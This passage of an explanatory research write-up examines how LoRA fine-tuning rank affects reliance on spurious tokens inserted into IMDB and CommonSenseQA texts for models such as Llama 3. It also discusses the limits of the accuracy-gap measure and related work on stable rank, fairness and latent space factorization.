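| CommonSenseQA, Llama 3 (8 billion) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

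On IMDB, the gap in accuracy between reviews with inserted tokens and clean reviews shrank as rank increased for the smaller models, which Mateos Salles and colleagues interpret as greater robustness. When they inserted only one token per text, the gap widened with rank in the smallest model, because accuracy rose on reviews with the token and stayed about the same on clean ones. The gap widened even when only a quarter of the texts in the class contained the token, and it widened more when at least half did.

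The effect of rank therefore depends on how prominent the spurious cue is, which is distinct from how strongly it correlates with the label. At the same insertion rate, the token's presence predicts the label equally well in both versions, which differ only in the number of inserted tokens per text.

#### What the gap measures

The gap has a ceiling, which makes the heavy-insertion results harder to interpret. If half of one class's test texts contain tokens, inserting them can raise balanced accuracy by at most 25 points with two classes and 10 points with five. The small Arctic model is at this ceiling on CommonSenseQA, so the measure can't show any effect of rank there. A model that always predicts the class indicated by the tokens when they are present can still show a small gap if it already classifies clean texts well. The Llama 3 gap of 0.9 points on IMDB is consistent with the tokens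 correcting errors on about 3.5% of the texts that contain them.

A higher-rank model may thus have a smaller gap because it has learned the real task faster, not because it relies less on the tokens. Results from longer training support this explanation. The gap for the small Arctic model on IMDB was 13.2 points larger at rank 1 than at rank 64 after 500 steps, but only 0.9 points larger after 30,000 steps. A better test would be to insert the tokens into texts of the other class and compare accuracy across ranks.

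Mateos Salles (2026) explains the reversal geometrically in a later thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*. The spurious token acts along one direction, which even a rank-1 update can represent, while the meaning of a text requires several directions. On this account, the token alone is enough to minimise the training loss when insertion is light, so extra rank only strengthens reliance on it. When insertion is heavy, the token no longer explains all the data, and a higher-rank update can use the text as well.

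Mateos Salles presents this explanation as a consistent set of assumptions, not a proof. One gap is that half of the texts in the affected class contain no token under either kind of insertion, so the token leaves the same examples unexplained in both cases. Alternatively, a single token in a long review may be hard for a rank-1 update to detect, and extra rank may make it easier. The reversal also appears with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the size of an update from its direction.

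#### Other evidence on LoRA

These models may differ less than their stated ranks suggest. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* finds that LoRA updates occupy a much smaller subspace than $r$ allows. Raising $r$ from 16 to 64 might therefore change the update very little, which would fit the nearly flat IMDB results at higher ranks.

LoRA doesn't seem to be systematically worse for subgroups than ordinary fine-tuning. *On Fairness of Low Rank Adaptation of Vision Models* found no consistent pattern across vision models and fairness measures, although LoRA did worse in isolated cases.

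*Latent Space Factorization in LoRA* keeps the rank at 16 and filters the information that enters the update. During training, it splits each layer's input into two learned parts, one for the task and one for whatever else is needed to reconstruct the input. Only the task part enters the update. The paper reports better robustness to spurious correlations than standard LoRA at the same rank.
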